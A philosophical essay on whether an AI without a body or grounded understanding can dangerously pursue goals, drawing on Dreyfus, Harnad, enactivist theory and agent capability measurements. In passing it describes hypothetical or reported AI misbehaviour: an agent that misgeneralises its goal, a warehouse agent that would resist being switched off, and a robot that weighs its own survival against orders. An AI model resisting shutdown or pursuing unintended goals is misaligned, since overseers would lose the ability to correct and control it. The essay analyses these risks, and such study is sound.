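# Whether dangerous goal pursuit requires grounded understanding of the physical world

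## The dispute and the terms it uses

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence often describe a machine that pursues some goal so effectively that it harms everyone in its way. The standard example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligent AI whose only objective is to make paper clips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells the story with a machine that works out how to turn sand, water, air and even people into paper clips, and does not stop until it has converted the universe. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that anyone who takes this seriously has misunderstood what a goal is. They argue that a program that has only processed text cannot want paper clips, or anything else in the physical world, because it has had no contact with them. Their critics answer that a system whose behaviour reliably brings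 about an outcome can do harm along the way, whatever is going on inside it.

The dispute is over whether something that has never touched a paper clip can want paper clips, and whether it matters if it cannot. A person can take the sceptical side on one question without taking it on the other.

The sceptics' case, the embodiment argument, has three steps:

1. A goal about physical things requires a grounded understanding of those things, meaning an understanding connected to the things themselves and not only to words for them.
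2. AI systems without bodies lack that understanding.
3. Therefore such systems cannot pursue goals about physical things, and so cannot pursue them dangerously.

Different writers defend different parts of this. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey of the technical field, describes embodiment as the foundation of intrinsic goal-directed behaviour. This claim is stronger than step 1 because it requires a body as well as a connection to things. Hanna (2024), in *The Myth of AI, Existential Threat, Why The Myth Persists*, holds that no digital computing system could match the "essentially embodied" mental powers of human beings, even in principle. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues directly against Bostrom's machine. She draws on research into embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body, to argue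 that human intelligence is a tightly connected whole that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense. She therefore doubts that intelligence can be separated from goals in the way the paper clip story requires. Her evidence is about humans, though, and showing that a machine could not be built differently would take a further argument.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Heylighen reach the same conclusion by different arguments. Dreyfus started from bodily skill. Heylighen starts from biology and argues that only systems that must keep themselves alive have goals of their own. He grants that a robot with sensors and limbs could in principle connect words to things, so his argument does not depend on step 2.

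### From a language model to an agent

Most of the systems in dispute begin as language models, which are large neural networks that learn to predict text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes this stage of training, called pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Given the tokens so far, the network estimates the probability of every possible next token. The training program compares that estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the network's internal settings to make that token more probable. Over hundreds of billions of words, tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Many models also learn from images and sound, but some are trained only on text.

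Developers then refine the network, partly by reinforcement learning. They let it produce answers or actions, score them, and adjust the settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This numerical score, called the reward, may reflect what human raters prefer or come from an automatic check on whether a calculation is right or a piece of code runs. A system trained this way may or may not come to pursue reward as a goal.

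The last addition is tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI agents as systems designed to pursue goals, which users often specify in ordinary language. Extra software around the model gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The model can then act without a robot. It writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result as input, and the cycle repeats.

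Suppose a warehouse owner gives such an agent, trained only on text, the job of keeping 500 boxes of paper clips in stock. The agent sees only an inventory number, and it can place orders and send messages. When the number drops to 430, it orders 70 boxes. If the supplier has run out, it finds another, and if the delivery is late, it writes to the carrier. The shelves stay full even though the agent has never seen a shelf, a box or a paper clip.

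Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, imagine a more ambitious agent of the same sort. It runs on a server, writes its own tools, browses the internet and has to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code repairs or small software utilities, compare the returns and put more effort into whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets past websites that block bots, but acts only on the agent's instructions, so every idea has to come from the agent. Ma and Narayanan assume for this thought experiment that computing power and energy cost practically nothing. Still, it is a useful companion to the warehouse example because it shows how much of a physical errand a person can do for a program.

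### Why such an agent might be dangerous

The argument for the risk starts from the claim that developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviour their training produces. An agent may therefore turn out misaligned, which means that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An agent with almost any aim also has reason to adopt instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with a further goal, such as holding on to money or staying in operation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalises this idea and finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power serves a wide range of final goals. Tarsney suspects,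 however, that the claim may not predict much, since one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring. If a misaligned agent is also capable enough to get past the people trying to intervene, the result could be loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way of regaining it. In the warehouse example, the agent would resist being switched off because, once it is off, nothing will hold the number at 500.

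The embodiment argument is meant to show that the agent cannot have a goal about boxes of paper clips, which would leave the instrumental goals with nothing to serve.

### Grounding and embodiment

Grounding is the connection that makes a system's inner states or words be about particular things in the world. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the psychologist Harnad, is the classic statement of the worry that computers lack it. Harnad describes someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters leads only to more strings, never to the things they describe, such as a horse. An adult who already speaks a language might manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as cryptologists do when they decipher ancient scripts. A learner with no first language has nothing to draw on. Harnad thought that a purely symbolic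 program was in this learner's position, because it rearranges symbols according to their shapes, and the symbols have meaning only for its users, as the words in a book have meaning only for its readers.

He proposed solving the problem by building meaning up from perception. A system would store copies of the patterns that horses produce on its sensors, learn which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. It could then combine such names to describe things it had never encountered.

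Harnad was attacking AI built from explicit rules and discrete symbols. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he proposed them as the part of the machine that would learn the features of horses. His conclusion therefore does not automatically apply to a language model. But the networks he had in mind would learn from sensory contact with things, which a text-trained network has not had.

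Coelho Mollo and Millière call the updated difficulty the vector grounding problem. They find five notions of grounding in the literature (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and argue that people regularly confuse them. The notion at issue here is referential grounding, which concerns whether a state refers to something in the world. They argue that some language models can have it, especially those refined with human feedback, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They do not claim that these models understand anything.

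Embodiment is a separate notion. It means having a body through which one perceives, acts and can be harmed. Language models run on physical computers, but *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) calls them disembodied because they lack continuous interaction with a lasting, spatially extended world through a single bounded body, alongside other embodied creatures.

Step 2 of the embodiment argument infers that a system without a body has no grounding, and this inference can be challenged. Ma and Narayanan accept something close to step 1. They argue that motivation requires a system to rank some states as better than others, and that a system that only tracks which symbols follow which has no such ranking, so it must come from outside the symbols. But they think a digital environment that responds consistently to the agent's actions can supply the ranking without a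 body. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that embodied grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot, but that the strong claim that a disembodied system can never reach general intelligence goes beyond the evidence. This position is too weak to establish step 2, because an agent could lack some of what a human knows about paper clips, such as how they feel or bend, and still have states that are about paper clips.

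### Two senses of "goal"

A functional goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards even when circumstances change, whatever its inner states mean. The warehouse agent has one, because if one supplier is blocked, it restocks through another. A thermostat has a very minimal one, since it can bring the temperature back in only one way. Harnad points out that we can describe a thermostat as following a rule about when to turn on the furnace, even though the device contains no explicit representation of that rule.

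A contentful goal is an inner state about an outcome, and it is satisfied if the outcome comes about and frustrated if it doesn't. When a shop assistant wants 500 boxes on the shelf, the want is about boxes. If the display shows 500 but the shelf is half empty, the want is not satisfied, even if the assistant never finds out. It is much less obvious that the warehouse agent has such a goal, or what the goal would be about if it did.

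In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) searched a 32-billion-parameter coding model for states that form before an action, persist while the model carries it out, and allow for different ways of doing it. They gave the model programming tasks with several parts and found a small set of components whose output encoded the part coming next. Three tokens before the model began writing that part, they could read off a correct description of it about nine times in ten. When they copied the encoding into a run in another programming language, the model usually performed the same operation in that language's syntax. This is good evidence that a language model can have an internal state that precedes and guides its action, so the guidance need not be just an observer's description of the output. But the states concerned things like checking whether a word is a palindrome.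 It may be easier to explain how a state comes to be about a palindrome than how one comes to be about a box, and the experiment was not designed to explain either. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), finds no strong evidence that these systems actually have the intentionality (the "aboutness" of mental states) that people attribute to them.

Distinguishing the two senses reveals a gap in the embodiment argument. Steps 1 and 2, if true, show only that the warehouse agent has no contentful goal about paper clips. To conclude that the agent is safe, the sceptic also needs the premise that only contentful goals are dangerous, which the argument doesn't state.

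An opponent can therefore resist in two places. One is to deny that AI lacks grounding, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do for some models. This reply needs a theory of what makes a state be about something, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The other is to deny that danger needs grounding, since a functional goal might be enough. That avoids the theory of meaning altogether, and it looks to me the stronger reply

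A sceptic could still reply that a system without grounded understanding might be too clumsy to control outcomes once circumstances changed in ways its training had not covered. Mitchell's objection is partly of this kind, since it concerns what intelligence requires. This version of the claim is about competence, so what AI systems turn out to be able to do will decide it.

### Consciousness, meaning and steering

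Arguments about AI goals often treat three questions as one: whether a system is conscious (whether it feels like something to be that system), whether its states mean anything, and whether it steers outcomes. Heylighen argues that language models feel nothing and have no drive to dominate anyone for the same reason, which is that they lack a living body that must maintain itself. The 2025 survey of language models defines intentional actions as ones a system "desires to perform" and fully controls, which combines wanting and steering. By contrast, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections to AI risk with replies, points out that the risk does not depend on whether machines have experiences. It also briefly dismisses the objection that an AI without a body cannot hurt us, saying that this ignores how connected the modern world is.

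The three questions call for different evidence. The warehouse owner can cancel an order and watch the stock to find out whether the agent steers. To find out whether any of the agent's states are about paper clips, the owner would need access to the network's internals and a theory of meaning to interpret them. Consciousness is even harder to establish. In his paper, Shanahan asks whether any conception of it both fits disembodied systems and stands up to philosophical scrutiny. An agent that isn't conscious under such a conception could still keep ordering paper clips.

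## Dreyfus's argument from bodily skill to goals about things

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the 1960s when students from its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory told him that they were succeeding where philosophers had failed. He spent the next four decades arguing that they would not succeed. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) set out his case, and *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) updated it. The later title refers to Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who held that people understand things mainly by using them and only sometimes by stepping back to describe them.

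### Facts, values and frames

The AI of the 1960s, which researchers now call symbolic AI, stored facts as strings of symbols and drew conclusions from them by explicit rules. Marvin Minsky, the head of the MIT laboratory, expected a program to have common sense once it held a few million facts about objects, including their functions. Dreyfus thought listing functions wouldn't help. An entry recording that a hammer is for hammering leaves out how hammers go with nails and other tools, why people build things, and the skill it takes to swing one. A programmer can add all this, but each addition is another bare fact that needs the same kind of context. Dreyfus's point comes from Heidegger, who warned that a value attached to a fact is only another meaningless fact. A program that stores "holds sheets together" as the function of paper clips still lacks the information that a clip will do for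 a contract on its way to a meeting but will rust onto the pages in an archive.

The hard part is therefore not storing knowledge but picking out, from everything one knows, what matters in the present situation. Dreyfus calls this the relevance problem. One version of it is the frame problem. When something in the world changes, a program that keeps a description of the world has to work out which of its stored facts still hold. When 70 boxes arrive at the warehouse, the stock number and the free shelf space change, but the price of paper clips and the name of the carrier don't. A person never stops to consider the carrier's name, but a program that works from stored facts needs some way to skip it.

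Minsky's remedy was to store descriptions of typical situations, which he called frames. The frame for a child's birthday party would list the facts that normally matter at one. But the program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party, and for that it needs another frame that specifies which features of the scene to look at, and so on without end. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes an example from a later edition of Dreyfus's book. To see two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have separated the shape and the hair from the shadows, which it can do only if it already expects a scene with people in it rather than, say, a picture of clouds.

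For some years researchers avoided this problem by building programs for tiny artificial worlds. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, describes Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which obeyed typed commands about a simplified world of blocks. In such a world, the programmer decides in advance what can be relevant. Researchers hoped to make these small worlds gradually more realistic and then join them up, but nobody managed it. Winograd lost faith in the approach and began teaching Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford.

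### The racing bet

Dreyfus's best-known example, from his 1972 book, is betting on a horse. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition, and a programmer could write rules for all of these. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race.

The programmer can add a rule about allergies, but the allergy matters only if goldenrod grows near this track and is in flower, so the program also needs some botany, a calendar, and a way to tell when to consult them. The quarrel is harder to write a rule for, because it could make the jockey ride carelessly or ride harder, depending on what it was about. However long the list of rules gets, something outside it can turn out to matter, because anything in experience can be relevant to anything else. Yet experienced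 bettors recognise such facts when they come across them, and Dreyfus admits that this ability "seems magical".

*Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019) also argues that programmers who analyse a race into factors bet like novices, who are often wrong. Experts do better and don't seem to follow any set method. If so, adding factors makes the program more thorough, but it still bets like a novice. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who was far more sympathetic than Dreyfus to the idea that the mind is a computer, wrote in 1983 that nobody had any idea how to bring a whole system of beliefs to bear on a single occasion.

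### Coping without rules

Dreyfus's own explanation is that people mostly don't search through facts. A teacher in a classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners and attends to the chalk marks on the board. If the room gets too warm, the teacher feels drawn to open the windows. Dreyfus calls this pull a solicitation. The teacher does not first note the temperature, recall that windows open, and infer that opening one would help. The teacher also doesn't need to work out that writing on the board leaves the windows as they were, even when the words written are "open windows".

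Experience builds bodily skill by changing how situations look. Dreyfus takes this idea from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Someone who has learned their way around a city, for example, sees streets that lead somewhere and doesn't need to consult a stored map. Dreyfus calls this skilled, unreflective bodily dealing with familiar situations "background coping". He uses the term especially for the general sense of one's way around that particular skills rely on. The frame problem never comes up for someone who copes this way, because they respond to a change only if changes like it have mattered before, and treat everything else as unchanged.

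A body alone is not enough to produce this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that continually consulted their sensors instead of an internal description of the world. Dreyfus calls this an important advance but compares the robots to ants, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn what mattered.

Dreyfus was more hopeful about the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits learn smells. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs until it finds food, and connections in its brain grow stronger according to how well the result met its need. When a smell comes to matter in a new way, the brain forms a new pattern of activity, and all the other patterns shift slightly. Everything the rabbit has learned therefore affects how it responds to the next sniff, and it has no store of separate facts to search. Freeman programmed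 the model on a digital computer, and Dreyfus did not object.

The rabbit's learning works because some things are good or bad for a rabbit. Dreyfus argues that to find significance in the things that people find significant, a program would need a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He says that computers containing such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world". The model would be part of the program, so the computer itself wouldn't need limbs. The requirement applies to machines meant to act intelligently in the human world. Dreyfus doesn't argue that a machine needs such a model to have any goals at all.

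### The extension to AI risk

To get from here to the conclusion that AI cannot dangerously pursue paper clips, someone has to extend the argument, because Dreyfus's 2007 paper is about how to build intelligence and not about catastrophe. Applied to the warehouse agent, the extension would go roughly like this:

1. A thing counts as a box only for someone who can deal with boxes, by stacking, opening, carrying or tripping over them.
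2. The warehouse agent has never dealt with anything in this way, so its word "box" is connected only to other words.
3. The word therefore picks out nothing in the world for the agent to pursue.

Others have applied Dreyfus's thought to general AI, though with somewhat different arguments. Ragnar Fjelland's *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020) revives Dreyfus's argument that computers are not in the world, and concludes that machines with general intelligence are impossible in principle. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025) instead uses mathematics to argue that the human brain and nervous system form a complex system that nobody can model well enough to run on a computer. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AI is not to be feared, as their subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, makes clear.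 Both works are mainly about what machines will be able to do, and neither depends on what an agent's word "box" refers to.

The move from step 1 to step 3 is doubtful because step 1 concerns significance, or what a box matters for, while step 3 concerns reference, or which things the word "box" picks out. Someone who has never handled a bassoon can still want to buy one for a niece. A follower of Dreyfus could fairly reply that the buyer copes with plenty of other things, such as shops, presents and nieces, and that the wish draws on all of this coping, whereas the warehouse agent has none to draw on. But to show that coping is the only possible source of reference, the follower would need a theory of what makes a state be about something, and Dreyfus's account of skill doesn't supply one.

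### A claim about competence and a claim about content

The extended argument conflates two claims. The competence claim is that a system without bodily coping will fail in open-ended situations because it cannot tell what matters in them. The content claim is that such a system's goals are not about things in the world, however well it performs.

If the competence claim is true, people have real protection, because an agent that gets lost whenever circumstances change unexpectedly is unlikely to outmanoeuvre those trying to switch it off. The truth of the content claim would not be enough by itself to protect them, since an agent with only a functional goal might still be dangerous.

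Dreyfus mostly defended the competence claim, and he treated it as something experience could settle. He took the failures of symbolic AI as evidence for his view, and Wheeler praises him for putting the philosophical dispute to an empirical test. It is fair, then, to count later systems as evidence too. His reasons may not apply to them, and they may succeed where he expected failure.

### Whether learned networks escape the regress

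The regress of frames arises only in a system that has separate facts and separate rules for applying them. A neural network has neither, because what it has learned is spread across its connections. If a language model's input mentions the jockey's quarrel, the quarrel can change the model's prediction without any rule for when quarrels matter, which makes the model more like Freeman's rabbit than Minsky's frames.

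Dreyfus and Dreyfus recognised in 1988 that networks avoided the assumption they had been attacking, but they predicted that the difficulty would return in another form. A network must generalise, which means treating new cases as the same type as the cases it learned from. An unexpected answer can be described equally well as a failure to generalise or as showing that the network was following a different definition of the type all along. Similarly, many answers fit a puzzle that asks for the next number in a sequence, and people agree on one only because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. The brothers suggested that a network might share that sense only if it had our needs and emotions and a humanlike body that could be injured.

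They were right about the difficulty. The coin-collecting agent had learned "go to that place" where its trainers meant "get the coin", and nothing in its training distinguished the two. But this is awkward for sceptics about risk, because the agent went competently to the wrong place instead of breaking down or wandering about. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal is exactly what people who worry about misaligned AI fear.

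Their suggested cure has held up less well. Language models have learned much of the human sense of what is reasonable from text that people wrote, and developers add more by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Neither gives the network a body that can be hurt. Part of the relevance problem remains for an agent, because it can't act on a fact it doesn't have. The warehouse agent sees a stock number. If the roof leaks and soaks the bottom row of boxes, a clerk walking past will notice the wet cardboard, but the agent will find out only if it asks or somebody tells it. Fodor called the general problem of knowing when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". An agent with a web browser faces it each time it decides whether to look something up.

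### Wheeler's demand for a mechanism

Michael Wheeler shares most of Dreyfus's starting points, including the debt to Heidegger. But he calls Dreyfus's treatment of the frame problem "radically incomplete", because it describes what skilled people do without explaining how a physical system could do it. Wheeler argues that scientists don't abandon a troubled approach until a rival shows some sign of working.

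Wheeler uses "frame problem" for the whole difficulty of relevance, which he divides in two. One part is acting suitably within a familiar context. He thinks simple, special-purpose mechanisms can deal with this, and his example is a robot that Barbara Webb built to model a female cricket looking for a mate. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the male's song, and she moves towards that side. The nerve cells between her ears and her legs respond properly only to the rhythm of her own species, so other sounds don't affect her course and she never has to work out which sound is relevant.

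The other part is moving between contexts when there is no fixed list of them, and a cricket's mechanism can't do that. Wheeler looks instead to networks whose parts keep changing one another's behaviour. Some of these simulate a gas that spreads through the network and changes how its units respond. Researchers had used them to control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, but he concedes that the evidence is "far from decisive".

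The two philosophers disagree most sharply about internal representations, meaning states inside a system that stand for things outside it. Dreyfus holds that any approach that uses them runs into the frame problem. Wheeler responds with the example of a robot that steers towards a light while avoiding obstacles. As it moves, it builds a temporary map that records only which directions to avoid. The map is a representation, but the robot never has to determine when to use it, because the map belongs to a mechanism that does nothing else. Wheeler accepts that he paid too little attention to background coping, and agrees that the brain probably supports it without representations.

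Language models are evidence for Wheeler's view of representations, although they look nothing like the networks he had in mind. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues studied a coding model whose representations of the next part of a task guided what it did. Language models also handle an enormous variety of contexts that nobody listed for them, which they should be unable to do if every use of representations led to the regress.

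Dreyfus made a concession of his own on the subject of learning, in a footnote to the 2007 paper. Freeman's model explains how a rabbit takes a smell as a reason to eat, but not how the rabbit gets across the ground to the carrot. Dreyfus says that this needs reinforcement learning, specifically an actor-critic method. One part of the system, the actor, chooses movements. The other, the critic, learns to predict how much reward is still to come. After each movement the system computes an error:

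δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the critic's prediction in the old situation, V(s′) is its prediction in the new one, r is the reward just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected, and the system becomes more likely to repeat the movement. If the carrot turns out to be stuck, the expected reward drops, and the rabbit switches to something else it has learned, such as dragging the carrot. Dreyfus adds that the rabbit can do all this without expecting a goal state.

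Developers train AI agents with methods of the same family, so Dreyfus accepted that a kind of learning available to machines plays a part in skilled coping. However, the rabbit's reward reflects its own needs, while developers decide what earns an AI agent a reward. A defender of Dreyfus can say that this difference is decisive, but that defence depends on needs rather than bodily skill.

### The competence claim against the record

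METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of what agents can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a new and harder set of tasks. They estimated a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026 and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

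The exact number of hours is somewhat uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long human experts take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

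Even so, nobody can get through a day's programming by applying a fixed list of rules. The agent has to decide which of many files matter, notice when an error message points somewhere unexpected, and drop a plan that isn't working, all of which are relevance problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The strong competence claim, that a system without a body must fail whenever nobody has fixed in advance what is relevant, is false.

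There is more support for the weaker claim that agents do worse when the task is vague or depends on knowledge that people in a workplace take for granted. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports OpenAI's figures showing that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons, the length of tasks that agents can complete with an 80% success rate. The horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than the one in OpenAI's internal data on real work, and 41 times longer than the one in Google's.

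METR also set tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and that the researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models have improved at designing tests, from clearly below the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones.

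Dreyfus would have expected agents to have trouble judging arguments. A rival explanation, which has nothing to do with bodies, is that agents are weak wherever good training signals are scarce. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and supply a reward automatically. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a philosophical argument is good. The rival explanation seems to me to fit better, since agents do well at day-long programming tasks and badly at scoring arguments, and neither involves much bodily skill. A defender of Dreyfus could still argue that all judgement ultimately rests on bodily familiarity, but would then have to explain why programming needs so little of it.

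None of these tests covers physical work. METR's tasks are mostly software, and an agent that can program for a day may still be very bad at getting a crushed box off a high shelf. So the competence claim could still be largely right for robots. It is less reassuring about the warehouse agent, which leaves the shelf work to the staff and only needs to be good at ordering, writing messages and noticing when something has gone wrong.

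### What remains of the content claim

No time horizon is evidence that an agent's goals are about boxes, so none of these findings refute the content claim. But Dreyfus's own account of skill makes that claim less useful to the sceptic. He says that a skilled person moves towards a better grip on the situation without mentally representing the goal or knowing what the best position would be. He compares this to a plane guided by a radio beacon that gives a signal only when the plane strays off course. If people can steer so well without representing their goal, the warehouse agent's lack of such a representation is no reason to expect it to steer badly.

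Dreyfus would still see a difference between the teacher and the agent. The warm room matters to the teacher because it is uncomfortable, and an empty shelf doesn't matter to the agent in that way. On this view, they differ because only the teacher has needs. A sceptic who relies on this difference has to explain why only a creature with needs can have a goal.

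## The argument that only living things have goals of their own

One explanation comes from the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that grew out of the work of the biologist Humberto Maturana and the neuroscientist Francisco Varela. Its supporters argue that a living thing has to keep making itself and can fail, so things can go well or badly for it, and that this gives it goals of its own. A program doesn't have to do anything to go on existing, so they conclude that nothing is good or bad for it and that any goals it serves are somebody else's.

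This argument covers more machines than Dreyfus's does. A robot with cameras and hands could stack boxes and still lack goals of its own, because it would have nothing to lose.

### What a cell has at stake

Maturana and Varela coined the word autopoiesis, meaning self-production, for what a living cell does. Chemical reactions inside the cell produce the molecules that make up its outer membrane. The membrane in turn keeps the reacting chemicals close together. If they drifted apart, the reactions would slow down or stop.

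Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, describe a procedure for finding such loops. An observer interferes with one process at a time and notes which others stop. Changing a thermostat's setting only makes a room warmer or cooler, but unplugging the air conditioner stops the regulation of temperature, so the regulation depends on the power supply in this sense. The observer then looks for a group of processes in which each one depends on another member and has another member depending on it. Di Paolo and Thompson call such a group operationally closed. It can still depend on things outside the group, as a plant depends on the sun.

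Closure alone is easy to achieve, even in a simple computer simulation, so enactivists add a further condition, precariousness. Every process in the group must run down without the others, whatever outside support it has. For example, a cell's membrane decays if the cell's metabolism stops repairing it. A system that is both closed and precarious is autonomous in the enactive sense.

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) brought goals into the theory through a tension. A cell needs matter and energy from its surroundings, but it also has to stay separate from them. It would starve if nothing got through its membrane and dissolve if everything did, so it regulates what passes according to what it lacks and what is around it. Sugar is good for the cell and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. Di Paolo and Thompson add that some bacteria are not attracted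 to chemicals they can't digest, even when those chemicals excite their sensors as food does. What a bacterium swims towards can therefore depend on what keeps it alive as well as on what its sensors detect.

### Why a program does not qualify

The same procedure shows that the warehouse agent's orders don't affect whether the file holding the network's settings survives. If the agent stops placing orders, the shelves empty, but the file stays on its disk unchanged. The agent's mistakes don't damage the file either. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) makes the same point about a chatbot: "what it says has no bearing on what it is."

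In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set three conditions for being an agent. The system must produce or sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, its norms must arise from that process, and it must be the source of its own interactions with the environment. For example, a hospital patient whom a nurse turns over in bed benefits from the movement but hasn't acted, so the movement doesn't meet the third condition. They find that language models fail the first two conditions and only partly meet the third, since a model with memory and tools can use its own earlier output to steer itself to some extent. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) adopts their conclusion.

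They don't require the norms to be biological. A person's habits also form a network that sustains itself, which is how someone can want to write a good philosophy paper without any bodily need to. This keeps the theory from implying, absurdly, that only needs like hunger are real motives. But it also means that goals depend on a certain kind of organisation rather than on life in the ordinary sense, so the theory can't rule out all future software in advance.

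Other writers describe the same lack as not caring. The philosopher John Haugeland said the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn, and Anthony Chemero applies this to language models. *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (Chemero, 2023) argues that a science of the mind must study people as embodied social animals. In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), Chemero says that people are committed to their own survival, while the models "don't give a damn". He uses this to explain why models make things up, adding one likely word after another whether or not the result is true. Even if Chemero is right and the warehouse agent doesn't care about paper clips, it may still chase a late delivery.

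*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a system can judge its own success, and whether the standard of success comes from the system itself. It concludes that language models fail both tests because they need an outside signal to find out how they did. The claim that they can't judge their own success is weak when applied to agents. An agent that runs its code and reads the error message is finding out how it did, and a bacterium also needs signals from outside. The argument therefore depends on where the standard comes from.

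Jaeger (2023) writes in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, "An algorithm's goals are ultimately always imposed from outside." Nobody assigned organisms the goal of staying alive, whereas even a self-driving car acts on behalf of the people who supplied its instructions, data and objectives.

But a goal can come from outside without anyone having chosen it. The researchers who trained the coin-collecting agent supplied everything that shaped its behaviour. None of them wanted it to run to an empty spot, and it wasn't acting on anyone's behalf when it did. Jaeger could accept all this and still say that the agent had no goal of its own. However, people who worry about misalignment have such cases in mind, and an unwanted goal still worries them when its cause is external.

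The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. He thinks people use "goal" for two very different things. Evolved creatures have bundles of drives that persist in every context and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve it, whereas programs have narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self. When a moth's markings deceive a bird, the genes for those markings spread, so the genes benefit from the deception. Boudry argues that a language model has nothing comparable at stake, because once it is in use its future doesn't depend on whom it fools.

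This requirement is too strict. A mule is sterile, so its genes won't be passed on whether or not it finds hay, yet it plainly has drives, which it owes to the selection of its ancestors. If a history of selection is enough, training might count too, since it strengthens whatever scores well. Boudry, following the researcher Eric Drexler, replies that developers select network settings and training methods, not whole systems that struggle to survive. That is a good reason to doubt that training gives a model a survival instinct, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can produce other persistent aims. Boudry also says that language models do nothing unless someone prompts them. That is true of a model on its own, but developers can have software prompt an agent every few minutes.

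### What it would take for a machine to care

Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that an artefact could also care if each part of its body depended on the others, all of them depended on exchanges with the outside, and nothing guaranteed that these dependencies would hold. It wouldn't need a human shape. He imagines a robot whose skills fade when it doesn't use them. Using them can make it overheat, but it needs the same skills to bring its temperature and energy back to safe levels. This robot might ask to put off a job until tomorrow. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

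In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon draws a more hopeful lesson from the same school of thought, proposing to make AI more like human beings, including in its embodiment, so that the same things will be relevant to it as to us. But Di Paolo's robot weighs its own survival against its owner's orders, and similar needs can make two creatures rivals rather than allies, as when two people in a desert have only one bottle of water.

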